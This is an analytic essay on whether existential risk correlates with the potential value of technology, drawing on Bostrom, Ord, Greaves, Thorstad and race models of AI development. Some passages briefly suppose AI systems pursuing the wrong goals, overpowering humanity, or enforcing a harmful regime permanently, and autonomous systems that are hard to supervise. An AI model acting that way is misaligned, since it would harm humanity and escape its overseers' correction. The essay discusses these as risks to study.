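# Whether existential risks and the potential value of advanced technology are correlated

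## Existential risk, humanity's potential, and the origin of the question

An existential risk is a risk of an event that would destroy humanity's long-term potential, either by killing everyone or by permanently limiting the survivors to a future far worse than those once possible. People who study these risks often compare them by probability alone, so that a risk twice as likely counts as twice as serious. This works if every existential catastrophe would destroy about the same amount of value, but not if some risks are more likely in worlds where the future could have been especially good. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the usual example, since the same technology might wipe out humanity or enormously improve its future.

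The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in a 2002 paper. His better-known 2013 definition covers risks that threaten the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, treats the two definitions as essentially equivalent. Ord does not list extinction separately because an extinct humanity has no potential left, and he uses "humanity" as shorthand that can include whatever succeeds *Homo sapiens*.

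Besides extinction, *The Precipice* counts two other outcomes as existential catastrophes: an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and a dystopia in which civilisation survives in a terrible form with no way out. Greaves gives the examples of a nuclear war that leaves a small population permanently at subsistence level and a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to control the whole world permanently. An existential catastrophe need not look like a disaster. In a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis's *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, Ord argues that if humanity's potential greatly exceeds its present state, then locking in the present state would qualify. His example is an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress. So a society cannot make itself safe in Ord's sense by renouncing technology forever.

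Ord illustrates the scale of humanity's potential with the billion years or so for which Earth will stay habitable and the more than 100 billion stars of the Milky Way, some of which will last for trillions of years. He deliberately leaves the exact meaning of "potential" open. Greaves concludes that talk of potential, properly understood, is talk of expected value in the statistical sense, and she rejects two other readings. The first takes potential to be the value of the best future that is still possible. On that reading, a world dictatorship with a 99 per cent chance of lasting until humanity dies out and a 1 per cent chance of falling would leave humanity's potential intact, which is absurd. The second takes potential to be what humanity could expect if it followed the best possible course from here on. This misses many of the scenarios that worry people, which are catastrophes precisely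 because nobody expects humanity to follow that course.

### Expected value, conditional probability and correlation

A woman sells ice cream from a van. Half the days in her season are hot and half are cool. If nothing goes wrong, she takes £500 on a hot day and £100 on a cool one. Her *expected* takings for a day are the average of the possible amounts, weighted by their probabilities. This is half of £500 plus half of £100, or £300. She never takes £300 on any day, but the figure is useful for planning because it is what her days average out to.

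Her freezer breaks down on 10 per cent of hot days and 2 per cent of cool ones, and each time she loses the whole day's sales. These percentages are *conditional probabilities*, the chances of one thing given another. Over the season the freezer fails on 6 days in every 100, and 5 of those 6 are hot. So someone who knows only that the freezer failed today should put the odds at five to one that the day was hot.

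Breakdowns and good selling days are therefore *correlated*, meaning that they tend to happen together. (If breakdowns came mostly on cool days, the correlation would be negative, and if they came equally often on both, there would be none.) The correlation costs her money. Suppose the van's battery also dies on 6 per cent of days, regardless of the weather. The battery costs her £18 a day on average, which is 6 per cent of £300. The freezer costs her £26, because the sales it ruins would have averaged about £433. Comparing only how often the two faults occur would miss this difference.

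The heat causes both the breakdowns and the high sales, so neither causes the other. Conditional probability measures how strongly one fact is evidence for another, and evidence is easy to mistake for a cause. Greaves gives the example of a dictatorship that takes over the world and is secretly impossible to overthrow, while the population goes on hoping. One day people discover the truth. Given that discovery, the expected value of the future drops sharply, even though it was the takeover that did the damage.

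For existential risk, the "worlds" are the different ways the future might go, as far as anyone can tell. Their probabilities express how well the available evidence supports each of them, since there is no season of days to count. The *potential value* of the future, V, is how much it would be worth if no existential catastrophe occurred, and it corresponds to the takings on a day when nothing breaks. The *expected value* of the future is lower because it is an average that includes the catastrophes.

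### Total existential risk and the equal-severity assumption

Total existential risk is the probability of an existential catastrophe from any source. Ord puts it at about one in six for this century. For the twentieth century, he guesses about one in a hundred, counting extinction and unrecoverable collapse. He stresses that these numbers are imprecise and open to revision, but prefers them to phrases like "a grave risk", which a reader could take to mean anything from 1 to 99 per cent.

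Comparisons of how much each risk adds to the total assume that the risks differ in probability and not in severity, according to *Total existential risk*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement. The entry defends this assumption by citing Ord's argument that permanent collapse may be somewhat better or somewhat worse than extinction, but both are so far below a future in which humanity fulfils its potential that the difference between them hardly matters. For example, if we invent values of 1,000 for a fulfilled future, 0 for extinction and 5 for permanent collapse, then extinction loses 1,000 and collapse loses 995.

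This argument is good as far as it goes, and it holds even under a fairly loose definition of catastrophe. Greaves defines a catastrophe as an event that removes a large fraction of the future's expected value, and thinks either 90 or 50 per cent would be a reasonable threshold. With a 50 per cent threshold, two catastrophes that threaten the same future can differ in severity by at most a factor of two, unless one is worse than extinction. The estimated probabilities of the various risks differ by far more than that.

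The loss in a catastrophe is V minus whatever value is left afterwards. Ord's reasoning, as the wiki contributors report it, shows that what is left is always small compared with V. But it holds V fixed, without showing that V is the same whichever catastrophe strikes. This is easy to miss because the definitions use proportions. Losing nearly all of a future's value is an existential catastrophe whether that future would have been modestly or enormously valuable, but vastly more is lost in the second case.

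Ord often reasons in proportions, sometimes rightly. In *The Precipice*, he considers whether humanity should rush to settle other galaxies, since more of them recede beyond reach every year. He concludes that there is no need for haste, because each year's loss is only about one part in five billion of what is reachable, and "it is this relative reduction in our potential that matters". Comparing proportions works in this case because rushing and waiting start from the same potential, but it is not enough for comparing two risks that tend to occur in different worlds, whose potential may differ.

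### The two exceptions

The wiki contributors allow that the equal-severity assumption can fail in two cases. One is what they call a hellish catastrophe, which destroys humanity's potential and also creates suffering on an astronomical scale. In the invented numbers above, the remaining value would then be perhaps minus 1,000 instead of 0 or 5, which doubles the loss. This exception is serious, but it concerns how bad the bad outcomes are.

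The other exception concerns V. The contributors, crediting Ord, write that some risks may be more likely in worlds with high potential. A technology that adds to such a risk would be "penalized" by anyone who judged it by total existential risk. Their example is AI, which adds the risk that its builders fail at alignment (giving it goals compatible with human interests) but can also bring humanity closer to realising its potential. Total risk includes the added danger but not the value of the future if humanity survives, so it can mislead people about how AI safety work ranks against other work and about whether a society should build AI at all.

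A risk can be correlated with V only if V varies, meaning that futures without a catastrophe are not all about equally good. Bostrom acknowledged something close to this when he wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if "likely scenarios fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, calls this view Dichotomy and argues against it. Two defences of Dichotomy imply that most good futures are about equally good. One is that any decent civilisation will eventually reach a near-ideal form. The other is that value has a ceiling, so that a hundred billion free and happy people on a restored Earth would already have a large share of all the value there could be.

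Against the first defence, the paper argues that future people, such as an immortal dictator, may never work out what is good, or may work it out and not care. Its objections to a ceiling are more technical. The most telling is that a low ceiling on good has troubling implications when there is no plausible floor under bad. If twice as much torture is always about twice as bad, but twice as much happiness soon adds almost nothing, then even a tiny chance of a hellish future can make humanity's survival look undesirable. Different groups may also divide the resources of space and use them well or badly, which would leave the future anywhere between worthless and superb. These arguments make it hard to take a constant V for granted, but they do not prove that V varies a great deal, and someone who accepts a low ceiling on value can still dismiss most of the second exception.

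*Beyond Existential Risk* also separates the two things an action can change. Let P₀ be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if nobody acts, and K₀ the expected value of the future given that humanity avoids it. Let P₁ and K₁ be the same quantities if somebody does act. The action then changes the expected value of the future, counting a catastrophe as zero, by

(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀).

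The left-hand term is the gain from lower risk, and the right-hand term is the gain or loss from a change in how good the future is if humanity survives. In the paper's example, one decision lowers both the risk and the potential value. A strong world government cuts the risk of extinction by bioterrorism this century from 1 per cent to zero, but it also makes civilisation more authoritarian and less diverse, and so worth 5 per cent less. If the original future is worth 100 and we ignore other risks, the lower risk adds 1 and the less valuable future subtracts 5, so the world is worse off by 4. Someone who looked only at total existential risk would still set up the government.

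In his 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom gave the beginnings of a reason to expect existential risk and the potential value of technology to move together more generally. He observed that as human powers expand, so does the scale of their possible consequences, intended and unintended, positive and negative. Ord builds much of his opening chapter on a similar thought. He thinks the risks that humans create now exceed all natural risks combined and will keep rising with technology unless people make serious efforts at protection. But he insists that he is not arguing against technology, because without it natural disasters such as asteroid impacts would eventually destroy humanity, and humanity would never flourish as much as it could. He expects biotechnology to bring major improvements in medicine and agriculture as well as engineered weapons.

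Greaves likewise lists AI among the technologies that pose very significant existential risks, but she also names "friendly" advanced AI as a candidate for an "existential eucatastrophe". Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt use this term for an event that raises the expected value of the future about as much as an existential catastrophe lowers it.

These sources suggest a correlation but don't establish one. Bostrom's remark is about the scale of good and bad consequences, not whether a catastrophe becomes more probable as the possible benefits grow. Ord's point that technology is essential to humanity's potential applies to technology as a whole, including the kind that lowers risk by deflecting asteroids. The wiki entry's example also fits its exception only loosely. The exception covers risks that are more likely in worlds where potential is high, while the example is about a technology that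 helps humanity *realise* its potential. AI could do that without raising the potential, by making people more likely to reach a future that was already open to them.

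## What it means for risk and potential value to be correlated

A correlation holds across a collection of things, such as the days of the ice-cream seller's season. People who suspect that existential risk is correlated with the potential value of advanced technology could have any of four collections in mind, and a correlation across one might not hold across another.

- Across different technologies, the ones that could do the most good also carry the most existential risk. If this is true, a government that knows only that some new field is promising already has a reason to keep an eye on it.
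- Across different designs of one technology, the most beneficial design is also the most dangerous. This matters to engineers and regulators, who have to decide how much usefulness to give up for safety.
- Across the different ways the world might turn out to be, risk is higher where potential is higher. This matters for ranking risk-reduction work, because it affects how much a given catastrophe would destroy on average.
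- Over time, risk and potential value both rise. This matters for timing, such as whether to spend money on protection now or leave it to later generations.

Only the claim about possible worlds matches the exception in the EA Forum wiki. It can be true when the other claims are false, and vice versa.

### Fission, vaccines, asteroids and AI

Nuclear fission fits the claim about technologies fairly well. It supplies a good deal of the world's electricity and made possible the arsenals of the United States and the Soviet Union. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) considers those arsenals a much greater existential risk than the first atomic test, which some people at the time feared would ignite the atmosphere.

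But fission doesn't fit the claim about designs. As Bostrom points out, a reactor has no chance of destroying the whole planet, and reactors are what supply homes with electricity. He adds that it may be very hard in practice to have reactors without somebody also building bombs. A country can choose the safe design for itself but not for everyone else. So fission as a whole is both useful and dangerous, even though the useful machines are not the most dangerous ones.

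Vaccines are a counterexample to the claim about technologies, since they do enormous good and lower the risk from disease. Bostrom lists them with antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors among the things governments should promote as a defence against biological weapons. A correlation can have a few exceptions, but a bigger problem is that the answer depends on how finely one divides technologies. Bostrom describes an experiment in which Australian researchers wanted a contraceptive virus for controlling mice and accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half the vaccinated ones. Genetic engineering counted as one technology is high in both benefit and risk, but counting vaccines and altered poxviruses separately gives one technology that is beneficial and protective and another that is dangerous and has little use. This claim is the vaguest of the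 four because there is no natural list of technologies.

Asteroid impacts show almost no correlation between risk and potential value. Bostrom cites an estimate that a body at least a kilometre across hits Earth about once every half a million years, and he thinks human extinction would probably take a larger one, perhaps 3 to 10 kilometres across. The number of asteroids heading for Earth doesn't depend on how good humanity's future could be, and it doesn't rise as human abilities grow. If anything, the correlation is slightly negative, because a civilisation with rockets and nuclear explosives would have a good chance of diverting an asteroid it saw coming.

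AI is the best example of the claim about possible worlds. Nobody knew in 2002 whether superintelligence, meaning machines far more intelligent than people, was feasible, or how hard it would be to build. Bostrom warned that the builders of such a machine might give it the wrong goals. In his example, a machine asked to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked. He also wanted superintelligence to arrive early, because it could help with other dangers. So if superintelligence is feasible, humanity's potential and the risk it faces are both greater than if it is not.

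Yet the claim about designs may be false of AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that superintelligence has a 50 per cent chance of being feasible. If it isn't feasible, the future can be worth at most 100 and superintelligence kills no one. If it is, the future can be worth up to 1,000, and engineers can choose between two designs. The careful design has a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction and otherwise delivers the full 1,000. The careless one has a 30 per cent chance of causing extinction, and delivers only 800 even if everyone survives, because it often misunderstands what people want. Risk and potential then rise together across possible worlds, whichever design the engineers pick, but move in opposite directions across the two designs. It would be a bad mistake to infer from the correlation across worlds that the riskier design must be better.

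### Raising potential and realising it

Suppose a farmer owns a dry hillside that may have water under it. If it does, the land could yield ten times as much. If a geologist finds water there, the farmer's estimate of the land's potential yield rises. Digging a well then produces the higher yield without changing the land's potential.

The same distinction applies to humanity if "potential" means the best future that is still possible, a reading Greaves considers and rejects. On this reading, potential can fall but never rise, because a future that was impossible yesterday cannot become possible today. She compares this to a person who skips a party where they would have met a soulmate, and so perhaps loses forever the life they would have had together. Greaves even doubts that potential ever falls on this reading, since hardly anything becomes literally impossible. For example, a quantum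 fluctuation could in principle reassemble humanity after extinction.

So if superintelligence is feasible, the future in which people build it and all goes well is already open to them. Building it adds nothing to their potential in this sense, though giving it up forever would greatly reduce it. Learning that it is feasible changes only people's estimate of their potential, but they have to plan with that estimate. In the invented numbers, the average potential rises from 550 to 1,000 after the discovery, because people can rule out the worlds in which the best future was worth only 100. The claim about possible worlds therefore makes sense even under a definition on which no technology ever raises humanity's potential.

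V, the value of a future without catastrophe, could be far lower than the value of the best possible future. Forethought's *Better Futures* puts humanity's chance of surviving this century above 80 per cent, but estimates that the future we should expect if we survive is less than 10 per cent as good as the best feasible ones. If the best future is worth 1,000, and we take the figures to be exactly 80 and 10 per cent, V is 100 and the expected value of the future is 80. A technology that helped people make better use of their survival could raise V substantially without improving the best future available to them.

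V may tend to be higher in worlds where a technology exists even if the technology doesn't *cause* V to be higher. Greaves describes two operations that distinguish correlation from causation. *Conditioning* on an event means keeping only the possible worlds where it happens and scaling up their probabilities. *Imaging* on an event means moving the probability of each world where it doesn't happen to the worlds that would have come about if it had.

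For example, suppose laboratories mostly attempt superintelligence when they have seen signs that it will work. Then an attempt is good evidence that superintelligence is feasible, so conditioning on the attempt raises the average potential. Imaging on the attempt does not raise it, because a government cannot make superintelligence feasible by ordering a laboratory to try, and the attempt fails in the worlds where it isn't feasible.

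A funder ranking risk-reduction work can use conditioning, because preventing a catastrophe saves whatever the future would have been worth in the worlds where the catastrophe would have struck. It doesn't matter why those worlds are valuable. A society deciding whether to build the technology needs imaging, or something like it, because it needs to know what building it would cause. Evidence of a correlation can therefore be enough for the funder but not for the society.

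### Existential hope

Total existential risk measures only the chance of existential catastrophe. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) introduce a corresponding measure for good outcomes. They define "existential hope" as the chance of an existential eucatastrophe, the opposite of an existential catastrophe. Their clearest past example is the origin of life, which may have made the expected value of Earth's future far greater. An escape from a seemingly permanent world dictatorship would also be a eucatastrophe.

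Hope and risk can rise together or move in opposite directions, depending on what people are doing. Suppose everyone knows superintelligence is feasible. Without it, the future is certain to be worth 100. With it, there is an 80 per cent chance of a future worth 1,000 and a 20 per cent chance of extinction, which is worth 0. Deciding to build it raises both hope and risk. Expected value rises from 100 to 800, so the decision is a eucatastrophe by Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, although it adds 20 percentage points to total existential risk. But once people have committed to building it, safety research that cuts the chance of extinction to 10 per cent raises the chance of success to 90 per cent, so hope increases by as much as risk falls.

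Greaves makes the second half of this point in general terms. If the future has two main branches, one far better than the other, making the better one more likely usually counts as both reducing existential risk and increasing existential hope. She adds that this fails when one branch is nearly certain. If success is 99 per cent likely in the example, achieving it adds only 10 to the expected value of 990, while failure removes all of it. People who are nearly certain of a good outcome will therefore see a technology only as a source of risk, while people who thought a good outcome very unlikely will see it mainly as a source of hope, even if both groups agree on what each outcome would be worth.

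Cotton-Barratt and Ord observe that Bostrom's older definition measures humanity against the most optimistic future it could reach, so failing to achieve a eucatastrophe counts as a catastrophe. They think this is an unnatural way to talk about things that never happen. If life fails to arise on a planet where it might have, it is clearer to call this a missed eucatastrophe than a catastrophe lasting billions of years.

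### Potential and technological maturity

Cotton-Barratt and Ord treat this as a matter of clarity, but others see a serious fault. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that Bostrom's concept of existential risk already contains a contestable view of what a good future is. Bostrom (2013) lists among the existential risks failure to reach "technological maturity", the level of technology that gives the highest feasible "economic productivity and control over nature". Cremer and Kemp point out that a billion years of sustainable and equitable life without major technical progress would then be an existential catastrophe, as would near-term extinction in a nuclear war.

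They also quote a passage from the 2002 paper in which Bostrom is open about this. He writes that "because of the way we have defined existential risks," failing to develop a technological civilisation would itself be an existential disaster, and that without technology, humanity's chances of avoiding existential risks would be "nil".

If this is what potential means, half of the correlation is true by definition. Any world that fulfils a high potential develops powerful technology, whether or not its inhabitants live better than they would have otherwise. The other half, that most of the danger comes from technology, is an empirical claim, and Cremer and Kemp report estimates that support it. They cite a best guess of no more than about 0.05 per cent a century for the risk of extinction from natural causes, compared with Ord's estimate of one in six for the risk of existential catastrophe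 from all causes over the coming century.

By Bostrom's definition, a society that gives up dangerous technology for good and lives contentedly until Earth becomes uninhabitable has a total existential risk of 100 per cent, which is higher than that of a society that gambles on superintelligence. The definition therefore can't describe a choice between a safe but modest future and a risky but magnificent one, because neither counts as safe. Cremer and Kemp complain that this leaves humanity only two options, to accept immense risks or to commit an existential catastrophe by declining them.

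The best reply is to define potential by value and leave open what is valuable. Cotton-Barratt and Ord do this by defining "value" as "whatever it is we care about and want in the world". Whether technology raises V is then an open question, and some people will think it doesn't. Someone who cares most about freedom and equality, and thinks people could have as much of both without industry, should assign the same V to futures with and without industry, so for them risk and potential are not correlated through technology.

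Cremer and Kemp anticipate this reply but think that a neutral definition tends to hide a researcher's values without removing them. Ord's definition is neutral as written, but *The Precipice* ends with an admiring chapter on humanity's expansion into space, and Ord treats a permanent return to life without agriculture as a catastrophe without explaining what agriculture contributes. They also find his plan circular. Ord wants humanity to make itself safe first and then work out what its potential is, in what he calls the Long Reflection, but people would already need to know what that potential is to tell what threatens it.

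That is a fair criticism of how people use the definition, but it doesn't make the correlation empty. Cremer and Kemp recommend studying the probability of extinction separately from the ethics of different futures, and that works well here. We can count only extinction as the catastrophe, then assign a value to each future in which humanity survives. In the example above, renouncing superintelligence means no risk and a future worth 100, while building it means a 20 per cent risk and otherwise a future worth 1,000. The 1,000 is clearly a judgement about value. A critic who thinks the modest future is just as good can replace it with 100, and the case for taking the risk disappears. Permanent dictatorships would have to count as futures of very low value in which humanity survives, which is a little clumsy but keeps the value judgement explicit.

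There is still a factual disagreement about whether the modest future is possible. Ord thinks natural disasters would eventually end it. Cremer and Kemp object that they have seen no convincing analysis showing that existing technology and redirected resources could not protect humanity. They ask why people couldn't develop defences against asteroids and supervolcanoes without developing the entire range of dangerous inventions.

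### Lasting risk and expected value

Even where potential is undoubtedly high, people may have little chance of living to enjoy it. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, makes this precise with a simple model that he credits to Ord. Every century of human existence is worth the same amount, v. Every century also carries the same risk r of extinction, and a century counts only if humanity gets through it. The chance of getting through the first century is 1 − r, of getting through the first two (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is the sum

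v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20 per cent a century, the expected value of the whole future is only 4v, the same as four centuries that are certain to happen. At 2 per cent, it is 49v. The potential value is the same in both cases. If we count only the billion years or so for which Earth will stay habitable, a future without catastrophe is worth ten million v whatever r is, and the expected values are still almost exactly 4v and 49v.

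Suppose an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves all later risks unchanged. Humanity's chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, or v/r in total. The gain is therefore f × r × v/r = fv, which doesn't depend on r. Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk falls from 20 per cent to 10 or from 2 per cent to 1, because when the risk is higher, the action removes more danger but protects a proportionally shorter future.

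Pessimism looks even worse if we measure risk reduction in percentage points. Reducing this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 0.5v when the risk is 2 per cent, but only 0.05v when it is 20 per cent.

Thorstad's model doesn't include a correlation, but one is easy to add. Suppose each century is worth 10v in a dangerous world, where the risk per century is 20 per cent, and v in a safer world, where it is 2 per cent. The dangerous world has ten times the potential, but its expected value is 40v, against 49v for the safer world. Halving this century's risk is still worth ten times as much in the dangerous world, 5v against 0.5v. But cutting it by one percentage point is worth 0.5v in both, because the tenfold difference in risk exactly offsets the tenfold difference in potential. So a funder who knows that the riskier world has more potential still needs to know how long the risk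 will last, and whether a given sum of money would reduce it by a proportion or by a fixed number of percentage points.

The same formula gives a high value to the future of Cremer and Kemp's modest society if it faces only natural extinction risk. At the 0.05 per cent a century they cite, that future would be worth 1,999 of the society's centuries. A technological society with a permanent extinction risk of 20 per cent a century would need centuries about 500 times as good to match it.

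If value grows over time, each cut in risk is worth more, especially when risk is already low. Suppose the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. A 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is then worth 0.5v if the risk is 20 per cent per century and 5v if it is 2 per cent. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, the figures are 4.5v and 495v. Most of the value in these models lies in later centuries, which humanity will probably not reach if the risk is high.

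All of this depends on the risk being permanent. Many people who think the risk is high now also think that humanity is passing through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils, after which the risk will be much lower. Thorstad calculates that if the risk is 20 per cent for two centuries and 0.1 per cent ever after, a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is worth 16v, compared with 0.1v if the risk stays at 20 per cent forever. But if the perils last for fifty centuries, the gain falls to about 0.1v. Thorstad argues by analogy that someone with a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of this weekend should do a great deal to survive it, but someone who faces the same daily chance all year would do better to enjoy the time left.

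The claim that risk and potential rise over time is therefore gloomier than it may sound. Thorstad argues that if new technology is why risk is high today, still more powerful technology might be expected to raise it further, unless people learn to manage it. Potential that grows along with lasting risk may add very little to the expected value of the future. Thorstad deliberately leaves aside the argument that the perils will be short because AI might end them by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity capable of managing its risks. A technology that was very dangerous at first and then kept people safe would fit the claim about possible worlds but contradict the claim about time.

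## How one cause can raise both risk and benefit

Hot weather raised both the ice-cream seller's takings and the chance that her freezer would break down. Many people think that power does the same for technology, and their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A technology's largest benefits come from its power to change the world.
2. The same power can do enormous harm through misuse, accident or loss of control.
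3. Safeguards do not automatically grow along with power.
4. So existential risk and potential benefit tend to rise together.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made an early version of this argument in a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He thinks people underestimate AI because the word "intelligence" makes them picture a starving professor with a high IQ. They object that intelligence is no match for a gun, but forget that intelligence produced guns. In his view, intelligence gave humans their power over other species, so a machine with far more of it could transform the world. Anyone who misses this will underestimate both the possible good and the possible harm, which is why he chose his title. He also thinks AI could be a powerful solution to other existential risks, so matters are less simple than they would be if AI were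 "a pure liability".

### How strong the premises are

The first premise is true by definition if "power" just means the size of a technology's possible effects. If it means something more specific, such as the ability to rearrange matter or outwit people, there are exceptions. For example, wiser institutions could help humanity waste less of its potential without giving anyone a new way to kill people.

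The second premise shows only that power *can* do harm, but a correlation requires harm to become more likely. Yudkowsky himself warns against inferring that something will happen because it can. A superintelligence could make cheesecakes the size of cities, he writes, but it doesn't follow that the future will be full of them, because making them may not be among its goals. He makes the same objection to the arguments that we shouldn't build powerful AI because it could wipe us out and that we should build it because it could save millions of lives.

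Power does affect the probability of harm in one way, though, because a technology can destroy humanity only if it is powerful enough. This suggests that the risk jumps from zero at a certain level of power, but doesn't necessarily keep rising after that. Once an AI can overpower humanity, making it ten times more capable doesn't necessarily make it more likely to try, but could still greatly increase the benefits if its goals are good.

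The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise. In the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the politician and economist Andrew Leigh treats the probability of extinction as rising with the stock of dangerous capability (A) and falling with the stock of defensive capacity (D). If we assume for simplicity that only the ratio of A to D matters, then doubling both gives people the benefits of twice as much capability at no extra risk, and the correlation disappears.

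Leigh expects defence (D) to lag behind capability. Those who build capability gain profits or strategic advantage, while much of the benefit of defence goes to rivals and to future generations, who can't pay for it. Each government can also hope that others will pay for safer laboratories and stronger controls on AI. Laws could change these incentives.

There is also a technical reason for the lag. Natural selection produced human intelligence without anyone understanding how it worked. Yudkowsky fears that AI researchers could similarly get a powerful system by accumulating algorithms that work, and then trust it without deeply understanding the whole. Weapons have also often come before defences. Guns are centuries older than bulletproof vests, and nothing yet stops a nuclear explosion. But defences sometimes catch up, and some technologies are mainly defensive, so the third premise is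 at best a tendency.

### Dual use, autonomy and speed

Knowledge or a tool is *dual-use* if the same ability serves both helpful and harmful ends. How much this matters depends on what else a malicious user would need. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a study of races between states to deploy risky technologies, mentions that criminals have stolen and used cyberweapons developed by the US government. Someone who steals a cyberweapon's code already has the weapon, whereas someone who steals the design of a physical weapon may still lack the materials and the factory to build it.

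Stafford and colleagues also describe how an AI system could cause harm without theft, malfunction or misuse. If a country had a system that could locate all of a rival's nuclear weapons, it might be able to destroy them before the rival could retaliate. In a crisis, the rival would have a reason to launch its weapons while it still could, so the system could make nuclear war more likely even if it were never used in an attack.

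Autonomy makes a system useful and hard to supervise for the same reason. Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. The friend is useful because Yudkowsky doesn't know the route; if he did, he could drive himself. But not knowing the route also means that he can't check it in advance, and if he has misunderstood where the friend is going, he may not find out until they arrive.

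Generality makes this worse. A program that can only play chess can do little damage, but one that can do the work of an engineer, a lawyer and a diplomat has so many ways of reaching a goal that nobody could list all the ones to forbid. People could keep such a system safe by requiring approval for everything it did, but then they would lose much of its benefit. Some accept that loss. According to Stafford and colleagues, major military powers have held back from fielding fully autonomous robotic weapons for fear of horrific mistakes.

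The speed and scale that spread a technology's benefits also spread its errors. A program that improves diagnoses can be in use in hospitals worldwide within days, and any mistakes it makes can affect patients just as widely. Automated trading systems have interacted unexpectedly and caused sudden stock-market falls called "flash crashes", and some researchers worry that automated military systems could start a "flash war" before anyone had time to stop it.

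The pace of development matters too. The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Let F be the capability of the best AI, running from 0 at the start of this period to 1 at the end. The chance of catastrophe per month is

[h(F) + k(F) × (speed of progress)] × e^(−S).

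Here h(F) is the danger of having an AI of capability F, k(F) is the danger of each step up to a more capable AI whose properties nobody yet knows, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. In the main version of the model, S grows steadily, and a year of safety research cuts all later danger to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. Capability accelerates because AI helps with AI research. At full speed, the first half of the rise in capability takes about 15 months. The second half takes only 3, which leaves little time to learn from each advance, and Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger falls in those 3 months.

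Slower development isn't always safer, even in this model. If all the danger came from having the AI, rather than from making it more capable, and the danger were the same at every level of capability, slowing down would just expose people to it for longer.

### Permanence

Dual use, autonomy and speed can all cause disasters, but people recover from most of them. As Leigh puts it, a government can repeal a bad policy and a war-ravaged country can rebuild. Existential catastrophes are permanent, and some of the benefits people hope for from AI would have to be permanent too. For example, an AI that ended the time of perils by managing humanity's risks would be much less valuable if its goals might change in a hundred years.

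Yudkowsky gives a reason to think that an AI's goals could last. Some people object that a powerful AI could rewrite its own code and remove any constraints its makers had placed on it. He replies that being able to change one's goals is different from wanting to. He wouldn't knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy committing murder, because he currently prefers that people not die. An AI that cared about people might refuse to stop caring for the same reason. The same reasoning applies to bad goals, since an AI that cared only about calculating digits of pi would have no reason to start caring about people.

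An AI's goals could be bad even if its engineering were perfect. Yudkowsky distinguishes technical failure, in which an AI doesn't work the way its builders think it does, from philosophical failure, in which they succeed in building the wrong thing. Suppose the builders sincerely believe in a harmful political system and make an AI that will enforce it forever. The better they are at making its goals permanent, the worse the result. Permanence therefore strengthens the link between risk and potential. But people have some control over how permanent an arrangement is, since they can keep it temporary until they are confident it is good.

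### Racing to the precipice

All of this could happen even if a single team built the technology with no deadline. Competition adds another link between risk and benefit, because a larger prize may attract more competitors and make each of them less careful. Stafford and colleagues note that fear of a German bomb was part of why the United States went ahead with the atomic bomb, despite the worry about igniting the atmosphere. Germany had already surrendered by the first test, in 1945.

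*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known model of this. In it, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI is a success with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise a disaster.

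A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. The number e is called enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/μ. The cost is an extra risk ε of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, or ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

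s = μ/(en),

or at total safety if μ is at least en. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1, each team chooses a safety level of a half, and there is a 50 per cent chance of disaster. Both would be better off if both took full precautions, but then either could gain by taking slightly fewer.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team wins, but the runner-up limits how careful the leader can be. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and has safety level s. To overtake, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, for an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e), so it is willing to do that as long as s is no more than Δ/e. A leader with a narrow lead therefore has to take big risks to keep it.

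Armstrong and colleagues also solve the case in which each team knows only its own capability. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

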